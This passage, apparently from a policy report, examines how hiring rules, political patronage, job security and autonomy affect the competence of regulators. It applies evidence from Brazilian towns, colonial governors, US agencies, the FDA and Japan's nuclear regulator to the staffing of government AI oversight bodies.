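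An impressive career elsewhere is not enough to prepare someone to oversee AI. A researcher from a leading AI company may know more about models than anyone else in a government department, but still have to learn how to get a finding through it.

### What happens when the party or minister changes

Where politicians control jobs, an election can disrupt a public service that voters were not thinking about. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, studied Brazilian towns where a new party had narrowly won or lost. New parties brought in new managers and lower-level staff across many services. In a companion paper, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, the same researchers found that the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher in towns where the party had changed.

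Test scores in schools run by the town were then 0.05–0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. The effect is small for one pupil, but it applied across all the schools a town ran. Other schools in the same towns, which the mayor did not control, showed no effect, so a local recession or some other shock is unlikely to have caused the fall. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, repeated the analysis and reproduced the main results.

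In the British Empire, a change of minister could affect how officials worked even when they kept their jobs. Until 1930, the Secretary of State for the Colonies could appoint governors at will. Xu (2018), in *The Costs of Patronage*, compared how governors performed when they had social ties to this minister and when they did not.

The data cover 456 governors in 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. Xu counted a governor as connected to the minister if they shared ancestors, both belonged to a group such as the aristocracy, or had attended the same elite school or university. Governors served six-year terms, while ministers lasted about three years on average, so the same governor could serve under both connected and unconnected ministers.

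Governors connected to the minister earned 10% more because they got better postings, in larger colonies closer to London. But the same governor in the same colony raised 4% less revenue a year when he was connected than when he wasn't. Most of the loss was in customs revenue, and connected governors also granted more exemptions from trade taxes. *The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu's summary of the research in Microeconomic Insights, reports that many of these exemptions went to the settler elite. This is close to capture, because governors the minister favoured were easier on the richest people in the colony.

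Both gaps disappeared after 1930, when an independent board began to oversee appointments. Xu concludes that patronage gave favoured officials less reason to perform well. The comparison of the same governor at different times is convincing because it rules out differences in ability. It is less certain that the reform closed the gaps. It applied to every colony at once, so none kept the old system for comparison, and a depression and a world war also occurred after 1930.

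### The case for political appointees

*How Patronage Delivers* (Toral 2023) argues that political connections can help officials do their jobs. A mayor who appointed a school's director can phone to ask how the pupils are doing, find money for repairs, and replace the director if results are poor. A director with no link to the mayor might wait months for the same repairs.

Toral studied school directors in Brazilian towns, where some are political appointees and others are chosen in other ways. Using difference-in-differences and a comparison of cases on either side of a threshold, he showed that appointed directors became less effective at raising pupils' learning when they lost their political connections. Appointed directors were also less likely to lose their jobs if their schools had just met a learning target than if they had just missed it, so mayors were not rewarding loyalty alone.

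Surveys supported the explanation. Appointed officials had more contact with politicians than other officials, trusted them more, and had priorities closer to theirs.

This is good evidence that connections can be useful, but it doesn't show that appointees do better than people hired on merit. The first test compares appointees who have connections with appointees who have lost them. A town could have effective directors under patronage, and better ones if it chose them by open competition and gave them the same access to the mayor.

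Toral cautions that the benefits may be greatest in places that lack other ways to make officials effective, such as a well-educated workforce or strong professional norms. Toral also notes that the ties that help a good mayor run schools help a corrupt mayor misuse those schools. A later article, *Turnover* (Toral, 2024), argues that governments that have lost an election also reshuffle staff before they leave, which disrupts services.

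Toral's findings fit those of Akhtari and colleagues better than one might expect. When a new party takes over local government, the old party's directors lose their jobs or their connections, and either could lower test scores. Patronage may work tolerably well while one party stays in power and do harm when that party loses.

It is harder to explain why connections improved the work of school directors but harmed that of colonial governors. One likely reason is that a mayor can check a school's test scores and visit the building, whereas a minister in London had to rely mainly on what the governor chose to report. If so, political control works best when the politician can judge the results and wants them to be good.

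A minister who receives a report on an AI model's skill at cyber attacks is more like the minister in London. Few ministers could tell a thorough test from a weak one, and they may want a particular answer, for example if the government has just announced an investment by the company that built the model. Toral's argument is still useful for the parts of an overseer's work that a minister can judge, such as whether reports arrive before a model's release. A good connection to the minister also makes it more likely that someone will read the reports.

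### What an exam can test

The Pendleton exams were practical. According to Moreira and Pérez, every applicant to the customs service took tests in subjects such as spelling, copying and arithmetic. Prospective clerks also took a bookkeeping test, and prospective gaugers had to measure something. An examining board marked the papers without knowing the candidates' names.

The exams suited the work because a bookkeeping test used the kind of tasks a bookkeeper did every day. The examiners knew the right answers, and the job changed slowly enough that a good score would still be relevant years later. There were also plenty of candidates, with nearly 22,000 people having taken the customs exams by 1893 and about 2,800 of them having got jobs.

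Exams are harder to design for research jobs than for jobs where the examiner already knows the right answers. An AI overseer that wants someone who can find ways past a model's safeguards could ask candidates to break into an old model with known weaknesses, and score them on how many they find. A candidate who had read the published work would do well. But the job is to find unpublished weaknesses in a model that came out last week, and no examiner can write those answers in advance. The few people who could judge an original attempt are the ones the overseer is trying to hire.

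Moreira and Pérez also note that an employer who selects only on exam scores cannot use other evidence that might be helpful. This loss was probably small when hiring customs clerks. For a researcher, the best evidence may be a two-year project, such as developing a new method for testing models. Under the 1883 rule, the office could not have hired a candidate who had done such work but came fifth in the exam.

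Finally, an exam can rank applicants, but it does little to attract them. If only five people in the country have a certain skill and all of them have offers from AI companies, a long hiring competition may end with no qualified candidates.

These findings don't justify letting ministers or directors hire whomever they like. In Brazil, party supporters gained most in jobs filled without exams. In a separate paper, *Who Benefits from Meritocracy?*, Moreira and Pérez found that the Pendleton exams brought in more "educated outsiders", people with a good education but few connections. An overseer that relies on personal recommendations could easily miss such people, especially if most of its staff come from the same few companies.

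An overseer can hire on merit without a written exam. It could publish the vacancy and its criteria, give candidates a few days to work with a model, and ask outside specialists to judge the results together with each candidate's past work. This leaves more room for favouritism than anonymous marking, so the judges should have to record their reasons. An ordinary exam would still work well for routine posts, such as those in finance or records.

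### What carries over to a small expert body

In the customs study, chiefs used their hiring exemption for far more jobs than before, without having to break any rules. AISI's exemption from open competition could be overused in the same way. There are good reasons to let an AI overseer hire a rare specialist quickly, but it could guard against overuse by limiting the number of exempt posts and publishing how many it has filled.

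How the head of an oversight body is appointed matters at least as much as how its junior staff are hired. In a body with a few dozen experts, one person may approve every appointment and decide which findings go to ministers. Fair competition for junior posts would not help much if a minister had given the top post to a loyal supporter. The evidence on governors is the most relevant here, because their posts were too senior to fill through a basic exam. An independent board that limited the minister's choice appears to have solved the problem in their case.

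Experience should matter in AI oversight too. The average postal worker in the study had only 1.4 years of service, and extra months on the job seem to have improved the work. An AI evaluator takes longer to train than a mail clerk, and a small team may have only one person who knows how a certain test works. But the clerks left because a party had lost an election, while an evaluator is more likely to leave because a company has offered more money, which hiring by open competition does not prevent.

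The size of the effects does not carry over to AI oversight. Aneja and Xu expect the benefits of political insulation to depend on how senior the officials are and how much their mission changes with the party in power. A letter to Chicago should go to the same address whichever party governs, but two governments can disagree about how much risk from AI is acceptable. Elected ministers should be able to decide how much risk to accept, even if they should not be able to change a test result.

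An AI overseer also has no equivalent of the Railway Mail Service's count of errors. If its staff wrongly conclude that a model is safe, the mistake may not be discovered for months, and the developer may be the first to know. A second institute could repeat some of the tests, which would at least show where the two teams disagree. Without such a check, a government could hire badly for years and not notice.

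## Does protection from politicians make regulators more competent?

Protection from politicians probably makes regulators more competent, because people have more reason to learn a difficult job if they expect to keep it. But job security does little by itself, because officials also need the freedom to use what they know, and AI companies can still hire them away.

### Why officials become experts

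In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) used a mathematical model to study when officials will make the effort to become experts. Much of what a good official knows, such as how the agency's records work, is worth little to other employers. Learning it takes years, and an official who expects to lose the job may never start because much of the effort would be wasted.

The model has two players, a legislature and an official, and two periods. The legislature first decides how much discretion to give the official, meaning how far the official may depart from a standard policy. The official then decides whether to make the effort to become an expert. An unexpected event then changes what the policy will achieve. An expert can see the event and adjust the policy, while other officials have to guess.

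At the end of the first period, the official can leave for a better-paid private job. An official who wants to stay keeps the job with a certain probability, which represents tenure protection. The legislature then decides how much discretion to allow in the second period.

Gailmard and Patty model two types of officials. "Slackers" care only about pay, so they take private-sector jobs and never become experts. "Zealots" also care about policy and will accept lower pay if they expect to shape it. Gailmard and Patty prove that, in this model, zealots put more effort into becoming experts when their jobs are more secure.

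**Example – learning to test AI models (invented figures)**

An official can learn to test AI models. The skill is worth v to the official for each year in the job, and the official has a probability s of keeping the job from one year to the next. The expected value of learning is:

v + sv + s²v + … = v ÷ (1 − s)

The skill is worth 10v if s is 0.9 but only 2v if s is 0.5. If the official needs a benefit of at least 4v to justify the effort of learning it, learning is worthwhile only in the first case.

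This is simpler than Gailmard and Patty's model because it leaves out the private salary and has no final period. Under these assumptions, a small extra risk of dismissal matters most to people whose jobs are secure. The value of the skill halves, from 10v to 5v, if s falls from 0.9 to 0.8, but drops by only a sixth if s falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

Discretion affects how much an official gains from expertise. An evaluator who cares about policy may be certain of keeping the job, but gains nothing from knowing how to write a good report if ministers ignore every one. Gailmard and Patty conclude that neither job security nor discretion is enough to motivate officials to develop expertise without the other.

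The post office study supports this theory's claim about job security, since delivery improved when staff stayed longer, even though the new recruits were much like the old ones. It does not test the theory's claim about discretion, because letter carriers had very little. According to Gailmard and Patty, legal tenure came only after the Pendleton Act, through a series of presidential orders.

The theory implies that the experts who stay are not neutral. They stay because they care about the policy, and they will use their discretion to move it towards what they want. In the model, a legislature can have "either politicized competence or none at all".

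**Example – a cautious expert (invented figures)**

Parliament wants safety rules with a strictness of 0, where negative numbers are too lax and positive numbers are too strict. New AI models often turn out more or less dangerous than expected, so a fixed rule is 6 too lax half the time and 6 too strict the other half.

An expert can see the danger and adjust the rule, but is more cautious than Parliament and aims for 2. If the expert has complete freedom, the result is always 2 away from what Parliament wants, compared with always 6 away under a fixed rule and no expert.

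Parliament does better still if it lets the expert move the rule by no more than 6. When the rule is too lax, the expert wants to tighten it by 8 but can only do so by 6, which brings it to 0. When the rule is too strict, the expert loosens it by 4, which brings it to 2, so the average distance is 1.

An expert who aimed for 8 and had complete freedom would be worse than a fixed rule.

The case for protecting experts from politicians is strongest when a fixed rule would often be wrong and the experts' aims are not too far from the legislature's. Frontier models change quickly enough to meet the first condition. The second is harder to judge, because people who accept a lower salary to test AI models for a government may well worry more about AI than the average voter does.

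The theory also fits AI evaluators less well than it fits most officials. Gailmard and Patty limit their argument to knowledge that is worth more inside government than outside it, because the job market already rewards other skills. AI companies pay for skill in finding ways past a model's safeguards, so an evaluator has good reason to learn it even in an insecure job, and can then take it elsewhere. Job security matters more for knowledge that companies don't need, such as how a ministry reads a technical report or why last year's test gave a misleading result.

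Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) reached a related conclusion with a model of pay and promotion. A government can keep motivated experts even if it can't promise to stop meddling in their work, but it needs quite different personnel rules when private employers also value their expertise. A government that copies the job protections of an ordinary ministry may therefore still lose its AI evaluators to private employers.

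### How agencies earn autonomy

Laws are not the only source of protection. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) argues that some US agencies earned their autonomy in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries by becoming good at their work and making sure people knew it. Carpenter calls an agency autonomous only if it gets its way on policy even when politicians would prefer something else.

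One of these agencies was the forestry bureau in the Department of Agriculture. Its chief, Gifford Pinchot, wanted control of the national forest reserves, which belonged to the Interior Department. The Speaker of the House, Joseph Cannon, had called the bureau a "cheat and a fraud". Pinchot publicised the bureau's achievements and won over groups with little else in common, including ranchers, conservationists and women's clubs. Congress transferred the forests to his bureau in 1905. Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that Congress had not envisaged.

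Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the US Department of Agriculture, campaigned for 20 years for a national food and drug law. His bureau sent Congress large amounts of data from its studies, and more than 100 organisations, including medical and temperance groups, supported the bill. Congress passed it in 1906, and the Food and Drug Administration now does the work it authorised.

The Interior Department had more formal power than either bureau but achieved much less with it. In 1902, Congress gave it more than $100 million to develop dry land in the West, with wide discretion over how to spend the money. Despite this discretion, its Reclamation Service had squandered its funds within about ten years, and Congress put all the service's projects under outside review.

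These cases suggest that competence can come before autonomy. If so, a study finding that autonomous agencies do better work may only show that politicians leave good agencies alone. An article in American Affairs similarly objects that Carpenter's definition works better as a test of an agency's capacity than as an explanation of it. Competence and autonomy probably strengthen each other, since an agency with a good reputation can keep its staff long enough for them to improve.

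Carpenter adds two conditions for lasting autonomy. An agency has to offer something politicians can't get elsewhere, and its supporters must come from more than one party or interest group. AISI has no legal powers, so it depends on this kind of protection more than most regulators do. It could meet the first condition as long as companies give it access they refuse to others. The second would be harder to meet if its main supporters were the AI companies, which might withdraw their support after a critical report.

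Politicians sometimes leave technical work to experts even when no law or campaign pushes them to. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* describes how an expert named Uhler came to run the US Steamboat Inspection Service at the height of patronage. Politicians filled the Post Office with loyalists, but nobody consulted them about Uhler's appointment, and he did not know of it himself until he was offered the job. This is a counterexample to the claim that experts need legal protection, but it is only one appointment, and an agency that relies on politicians' restraint has no defence if they change their minds.

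### Too little autonomy and too much

Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, argues that agencies perform best with moderate autonomy and badly with very little or with complete autonomy. If politicians give an agency many detailed instructions, especially ones that conflict or dictate whom to hire, its staff cannot use their judgement. An agency with complete autonomy sets its own goals, as the German and Japanese armed forces did before the two world wars, when they took over foreign policy from their governments.

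The best amount of autonomy also depends on how capable the agency is. Fukuyama would give a lot of autonomy to an agency full of well-trained professionals, because micromanagement is usually the greater danger. An agency full of incompetent political appointees needs stricter rules. This implies that a government should give an AI overseer more autonomy as it hires specialists.

Fukuyama's curves were hypothetical, and the 2013 paper explains why they are hard to test. Researchers often ask experts how autonomous an agency is, but the experts may define autonomy differently. Counting political appointees is more objective, but it misses the lack of autonomy in an agency staffed entirely by career officials whose minister sends them contradictory orders.

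In *Calibrating autonomy*, Bersch and Fukuyama tested the idea by distinguishing two kinds of autonomy. Independence is freedom from politicians and their appointees, while discretion is freedom from detailed laws and rules. In 2018 they surveyed more than 3,200 Brazilian federal officials, about 60% of them political appointees. They combined the answers with personnel records from 95 agencies and measured each agency's capacity by its salaries, career lengths, resources and share of expert staff.

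According to CDDRL's *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a summary from the Stanford centre where Fukuyama works, officials who considered their agency more independent also rated its work more highly, with no sign that too much independence was harmful. Discretion, however, followed the upside-down U, with lower ratings where there were too many rules or too few. The results held after controlling for party membership, type of appointment, and the agency's size and budget.

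This survey provides some of the most relevant evidence because it separates political interference from red tape and compares agencies within one country. But the same officials rated both their agency's independence and its quality, and those who are proud of where they work may exaggerate both. The survey also cannot show whether independence improved the work or good work brought independence, as it did for Pinchot's foresters.

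If the results are right, an AI overseer should keep ministers out of individual findings but still have written rules for its tests. For example, it could publish in advance how it chooses which dangers to test for. That would leave its staff less room to favour a company they like and make it harder for a minister to have an inconvenient test dropped.

Freedom from politicians does not guarantee independent judgement either. *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Caughey et al.) defines autonomy as independence of both will and action. An evaluator who takes no orders but has come to see every risk as the companies see it is independent only in action.

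### Independence in law and in practice

Legal protection is of little use if politicians can ignore it. In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2013) compared regulators' formal independence with their actual independence and found that agencies with more independence in law tended to have more of it in practice. This is a good reason to write protections into law, though a minister may still find a way to put pressure on an agency with strong legal independence.

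Protection against dismissal also doesn't stop experienced staff from resigning. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2021) followed the careers of US federal employees from 1988 to 2011. Senior career officials were more likely to leave after a presidential election, particularly if their agency's views were far from the new president's.

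*Politicization and Expertise* (Richardson 2019) uses a survey of US federal executives to study the officials who stay as well as those who leave. Politicisation was associated with a greater wish to leave and less investment in expertise. Gailmard and Patty's theory predicts this, because officials who lose influence over policy have less reason to learn. The survey is weaker evidence than a record of what officials did, because executives who are unhappy for other reasons may also complain about political control.

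Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) found a downside to protecting officials. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, they matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data. Political appointees turned over with each president, but civil servants did not, so many officials worked under a president from the other party. The researchers then compared how individual procurement officers, who manage government contracts, performed under presidents of different parties.

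When the officer and the president were from different parties, contracts had larger cost overruns, by about 8% of the average overrun. If the average contract went $100,000 over budget, an officer from the other party would go over by about $8,000 more. Spenkuch and colleagues think the likely cause is morale, because officers who disagree with the president care less about the agency's mission.

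Colonial governors in Xu's study did worse when they had ties to the minister, while the procurement officers did worse when they had less in common with the president. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a governor's ties were personal and may have protected him from the consequences of poor work. Sharing a president's goals gives an officer a reason to work harder without giving him that protection.

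An 8% rise in overruns does not justify replacing the civil service at every election. The new officers might agree with the president, but they would have to learn the job, and the Brazilian schools show how much harm that can do. For an AI overseer, the finding suggests that evaluators whom a minister can't remove may still lose motivation under a government that doesn't care about their results.

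### The democratic objection

The main argument against protecting experts is that voters lose control of them. Voters can remove a government, but if the government can't remove its officials, an election may change very little. Gailmard and Patty's theory strengthens this objection because it predicts that the most expert officials will have aims of their own.

The US Post Office shows both the danger and the value of protecting an agency from politicians. In Carpenter's account, one of its officials, Anthony Comstock, turned it into the most feared moral police force the country had known, with powers over material it considered obscene. Most people today would want elected politicians to restrain such an agency. But when President Theodore Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to use Comstock's force against their political opponents, postal officials refused.

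Fukuyama takes the objection seriously in a lecture that Moynihan excerpts in *Fukuyama's Defense of the Deep State*. He argues that elected leaders should decide how to balance competing public goods, and experts should carry out the decision. During the Covid pandemic, for example, he thinks health officials should have advised on school closures without having the final word, because they naturally put health ahead of education and jobs. He also accepts that US dismissal rules have made it hard to discipline poor performers.

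The lecture describes five ways American politicians control agencies. Each could apply to an AI overseer, but some threaten honest findings more than others.

| Means of control | US example | Possible use with an AI overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules set in advance | Agencies must consult the public on new regulations | A law lists the dangers to test for |
| Review afterwards | Court cases and congressional hearings | A committee questions the director about a missed danger |
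| Appointment | The president nominates cabinet members, and the Senate confirms them | A minister chooses the director from a shortlist |
| Removal | The president dismisses senior officials | A minister dismisses the director |
| One-off intervention | The president pardons someone | A minister blocks a single report |

Bersch and Fukuyama's review, *Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy*, finds that democracies use different combinations of methods to keep officials accountable. Some rely more on review afterwards and less on rules set in advance than the American system does.

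One way to meet the objection is to give the overseer a fixed mandate. Parliament could decide how much risk is acceptable, and the overseer would report whether a model exceeds it. This leaves the political choice to elected people, but the division is never perfect, because deciding what test score counts as a serious danger involves both expertise and values. Parliament could approve the threshold in advance, before anyone knows which company's model will cross it.

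Another reply is to publish the overseer's findings. A minister could still reject its advice, but only openly, and voters could then judge both of them. Outside researchers could also check the overseer's methods, which would expose any exaggeration. Publication works less well for tests on biological weapons or cyber attacks, where the details could help an attacker. The overseer could show those results privately to a small committee of legislators.

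Fukuyama prefers strong review of an agency's decisions afterwards to layers of rules beforehand, because the rules slow the agency down even when it is doing well. Legislators could question the director of an AI oversight agency every year and change the agency's mandate if they disliked the results. But they would need their own technical advice to notice a weak test, and an annual hearing may come months after a company has released a dangerous model.

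These replies are fairly convincing for a body that only tests models and publishes results, because it takes no decisions away from elected politicians. A body that can order a company to withdraw a model needs closer political supervision, and companies need a right of appeal. In either case, ministers don't need the power to change test results, and lazy or incompetent evaluators can still be dismissed.

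### US law in late 2026

In June 2026, legal protection became weaker for both the heads of US agencies and some of their senior staff.

On 29 June, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* 6–3. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026), the Court held that Congress cannot restrict the president's power to dismiss the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect members of certain independent commissions from dismissal.

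The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. President Trump dismissed Slaughter in March 2025 without alleging any of these, and told her only that her continued service did not fit the administration's priorities, as NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports.

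Supporters see the ruling as a victory for democracy. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, stresses that a president of any party has the power to remove people who exercise executive authority. This argument against protecting officials from removal is persuasive for a commissioner who sets policy, but less so for an expert who reports test results.

The ruling does not cover every official. According to NPR, Chief Justice Roberts named the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as bodies that do not necessarily have executive power. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a separate, narrow decision in which the Court found that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve official argue her case before firing her.

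Among the people who oversee AI, the ruling most directly affects the commissioners of agencies such as the FTC, which could act against an AI company that misleads consumers. It changes little for CAISSI (still called CAISI when the Court ruled), which is part of the Commerce Department and has never been an independent commission. The ruling may have its greatest effect on agencies that don't yet exist. If Congress created an AI regulator with the power to block a model's release, it could probably no longer protect the regulator's leaders from dismissal. A body that only tested models might have a stronger case that it doesn't exercise executive power, but the two examples that Roberts gave are very unlike a testing centre.

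The other change affects career officials. On 3 June, Trump signed an executive order that moved about 8,000 high-ranking civil servants into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, whose members the government can fire for any reason (Hsu (2026), in *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*). The order revived the idea behind Schedule F, a 2020 order that President Biden cancelled. Agencies had one week to reclassify the jobs, which the administration described as policy-related (Wagner (2026), in *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*).

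The order took effect at once, but its full extent was unclear. In July, more than 50 Democratic members of Congress asked for details because the administration had published very little about which jobs it had moved (Wagner, 2026, *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*). In August, the State Department was looking for more jobs to convert, according to *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026).

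The administration has not made clear whether any of the 8,000 jobs are at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The order is aimed at senior staff in policy roles, so an engineer who runs tests is a less likely target than a manager who advises the Commerce Secretary on the results. But these managers decide what the Secretary hears. In the earlier example, if their chance of keeping the job each year fell from 90% to 80%, expertise useful only in government would be worth half as much to them.

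Fukuyama predicted that Schedule F would make the civil service more politically biased and less competent. It is too early to test that prediction on the 2026 order. The most useful early evidence would be how many reclassified officials leave and whether their replacements know the work as well.

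## What do drug, nuclear and aviation regulators show about technical staff?

Drug, nuclear and aviation regulators all need technical staff, but when they failed, a lack of skill was rarely the only cause. The US drug regulator worked faster after it hired more experts, though deadlines may have led it to miss some dangers. Japan's nuclear regulator knew too little and was too close to the industry. The US aviation regulator had capable engineers, but Boeing did not tell them everything, and their own managers sometimes overruled them.

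These cases show whether regulators find dangers and act on them, which the country scores do not measure. A regulator can fail because its staff don't know enough to find a danger, because they aren't free to act on what they find, or because the law gives them no power to act.

### More drug reviewers, faster reviews

A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. By the early 1990s approvals had fallen behind because the agency was short of staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008). In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge companies for reviews. The agency had to spend the fees on reviewing drugs and agreed to meet deadlines.

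*Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, shows that full-time posts for reviewing drugs and biological products rose from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,346 in 2000. The median time to approve a standard drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. For priority drugs, which the FDA expects to be much better than existing treatments, it fell from 21 months to 6.

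User fees could have sped up the FDA's reviews by paying for more staff, or by making the agency keener to please the companies that paid. Olson notes in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA* that many people wondered how a change in the source of funding could have such a large effect.

*Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) examined 843 applications that companies submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff, and the amount of funding for staff mattered much more than whether it came from the government or from industry fees. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003) reported that federal money had already been paying for rapid growth in the number of reviewers for about five years before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act introduced those fees.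 Mark Fendrick, one of the researchers on the study, concluded that a government worried about industry influence could pay for reviewers in other ways.

The estimate of 3.3 months saved per 100 staff cannot apply to every increase in staff. The agency gained 1,069 reviewing posts between 1992 and 2000. At that rate, reviews would have become about 35 months shorter, which is more time than the review of a standard drug took in 1993. Either the benefit shrinks as an agency grows, or the researchers counted staff more narrowly than the auditors did.

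As the FDA hired staff for drug reviews, posts in the rest of the agency fell from 7,736 to 6,571. This was partly because the Act required the agency to keep up its own spending on drug reviews, and partly because Congress did not fund pay rises. As a result, the agency inspected fewer makers of medical devices.

FDA reviewers had little time for training. The agency encouraged them to spend about 20 days a year on training and professional development, but those who reviewed biological products averaged about 12 in 2000 and 2001. Preparing for and holding one full meeting with a company took between 125 and 545 hours of staff time, and companies requested 1,471 meetings in 2001. In one industry survey, 27% of companies said that reviewers' lack of expertise was delaying approvals, up from 17% in 1995. Companies have a reason to blame reviewers for delays, but the FDA's own training records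 are consistent with their complaint.

Many reviewers also left. GAO compared the average share of staff who left each year from 1998 to 2000 with the shares at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal research agency, and across the government.

| Occupation | FDA | NIH | Whole government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical statistician | 14.1% | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| Medical officer | 10.5% | 4.7% | 9.0% |
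| Pharmacologist | 9.6% | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| Biologist | 9.5% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Microbiologist | 9.3% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Chemist | 5.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |

FDA officials blamed staff departures on higher salaries in the drug industry, which wanted people who knew how the agency reviewed applications. This demand is a problem for Gailmard and Patty's theory, which assumes that such knowledge is worth little outside government. It also suggests that AI companies may come to value evaluators for knowing how a government tests models, as well as for their technical skill.

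### Deadlines and drug safety

A fast review helps patients who are waiting for a drug, but reviewers also need to notice the drug's dangers. One rough check is how many drugs companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Of the 193 new drugs that the FDA approved in the eight years before the fees, companies withdrew 6, or 3.1%. Of the 259 it approved in the next eight years, they withdrew 9, or 3.5%. The auditors called this an increase, but at the old rate companies would have withdrawn about 8, just one fewer.

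The auditors also found that the withdrawal rate rose from 1.56% for drugs approved in 1993–1996 to 5.34% for those approved in 1997–2000. The FDA reasonably objected that there were too few withdrawals to support the comparison. A withdrawal also does not always mean that a reviewer made a mistake. The allergy drug Seldane, for example, was dangerous when people took it with medicines that its label warned against.

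Carpenter and two colleagues studied the deadlines more directly in 2008, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The FDA had promised to decide on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and priority ones within 6. No law required it to meet these deadlines, but Congress considered them when deciding whether to renew the fees, which paid for about half of review costs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later*. If the FDA missed too many deadlines, it could therefore lose the money for its reviewers.

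The FDA approved many drugs right before the deadline, as Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008), and these drugs were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008), Carpenter said they were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn, while Insurance Journal reported 5.5 times. Companies withdraw so few drugs that moving two or three from one group to the other could change the figure a lot.

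According to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*, the FDA disputed the study. Another possible explanation is that difficult applications take longer to review, so riskier drugs may be more likely to reach the deadline. The comparison partly accounts for this because it included drugs that took even longer. *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval process?* (Wolfe, 2014) describes a later study in which withdrawals and the most serious safety warnings rose after the approval process changed. But comparing drugs from before and after the Act cannot separate the effect of deadlines from the effects of other changes.

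Deadlines do not always push reviewers towards approval. The FDA could also meet a deadline by sending the company a list of problems to fix, which started another round of review. The share of standard applications approved in the first round fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001.

The FDA could refuse any drug, so legal power was not the problem. Skill clearly mattered, because more reviewers meant faster decisions. The evidence on independence is mixed. Industry money itself had little effect on speed, but it came with deadlines that may have made some decisions worse. Psychiatric Times reported that Carpenter and colleagues recommended relying more on staff and less on deadlines, which they expected to be just as fast without the added risk. A government that charges AI companies for tests should therefore look carefully at any conditions attached to the fees.

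### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan and cut off the power that cooled its reactors, and three of them melted down. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the station, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated it.

Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The government set it up in 2001 with about 260 staff, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*. About 90 of the staff came from the science agency, which had failed to properly inspect a fuel plant at Tokaimura before an accident there killed two workers in 1999.

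The government had tried several times to strengthen oversight, but it remained weak. After the Tokaimura accident, the government raised the staff of a separate advisory commission from 20 to 92 and had it double-check NISA's work. After TEPCO admitted falsifying safety records in 2002, parliament created another organisation for inspections and analysis. An IAEA mission praised Japan in 2007 for updating its system, less than four years before the disaster.

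Japan's reactor law already allowed the government to suspend or revoke a licence, and it provided for fines and imprisonment. But the national laws and ministerial orders set no specific safety criteria for power reactors, so an official who wanted a higher sea wall could not point to a rule that required one.

The Japanese parliament's investigation of the Fukushima accident (NAIIC, 2012) blamed regulators' lack of both expertise and independence. It concluded that the regulators knew less than the companies they supervised, which had led to capture. The regulators put off new rules and left many safety measures voluntary.

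But the commission also found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but the regulator gave the company no specific instructions to do so. By then the main problem was that nobody acted on what they knew, though better engineers might have argued more forcefully.

Job rotation made both problems worse. Officials in Japanese ministries usually change posts every few years, so someone could regulate reactors for a while and then return to promoting them. That left little time to become an expert and gave the official a good reason not to upset future colleagues. Officials had job security, but it did not make them experts because it did not keep them in a specialist post. An AI overseer that borrows generalists from other departments for two years at a time could have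 the same problems.

The cabinet set up a separate inquiry, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, which interviewed 772 people. Its *Final Report on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations* (2012) found that both TEPCO and NISA had prepared too little for tsunamis and severe accidents. It recommended giving a new regulator the authority, money and staff to work independently.

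### The new regulator and the no-return rule

In September 2012, the Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both NISA and the advisory commission. It belongs to the environment ministry instead of the economy ministry. A "no-return rule" stops its staff from moving back to the ministries that promote nuclear power.

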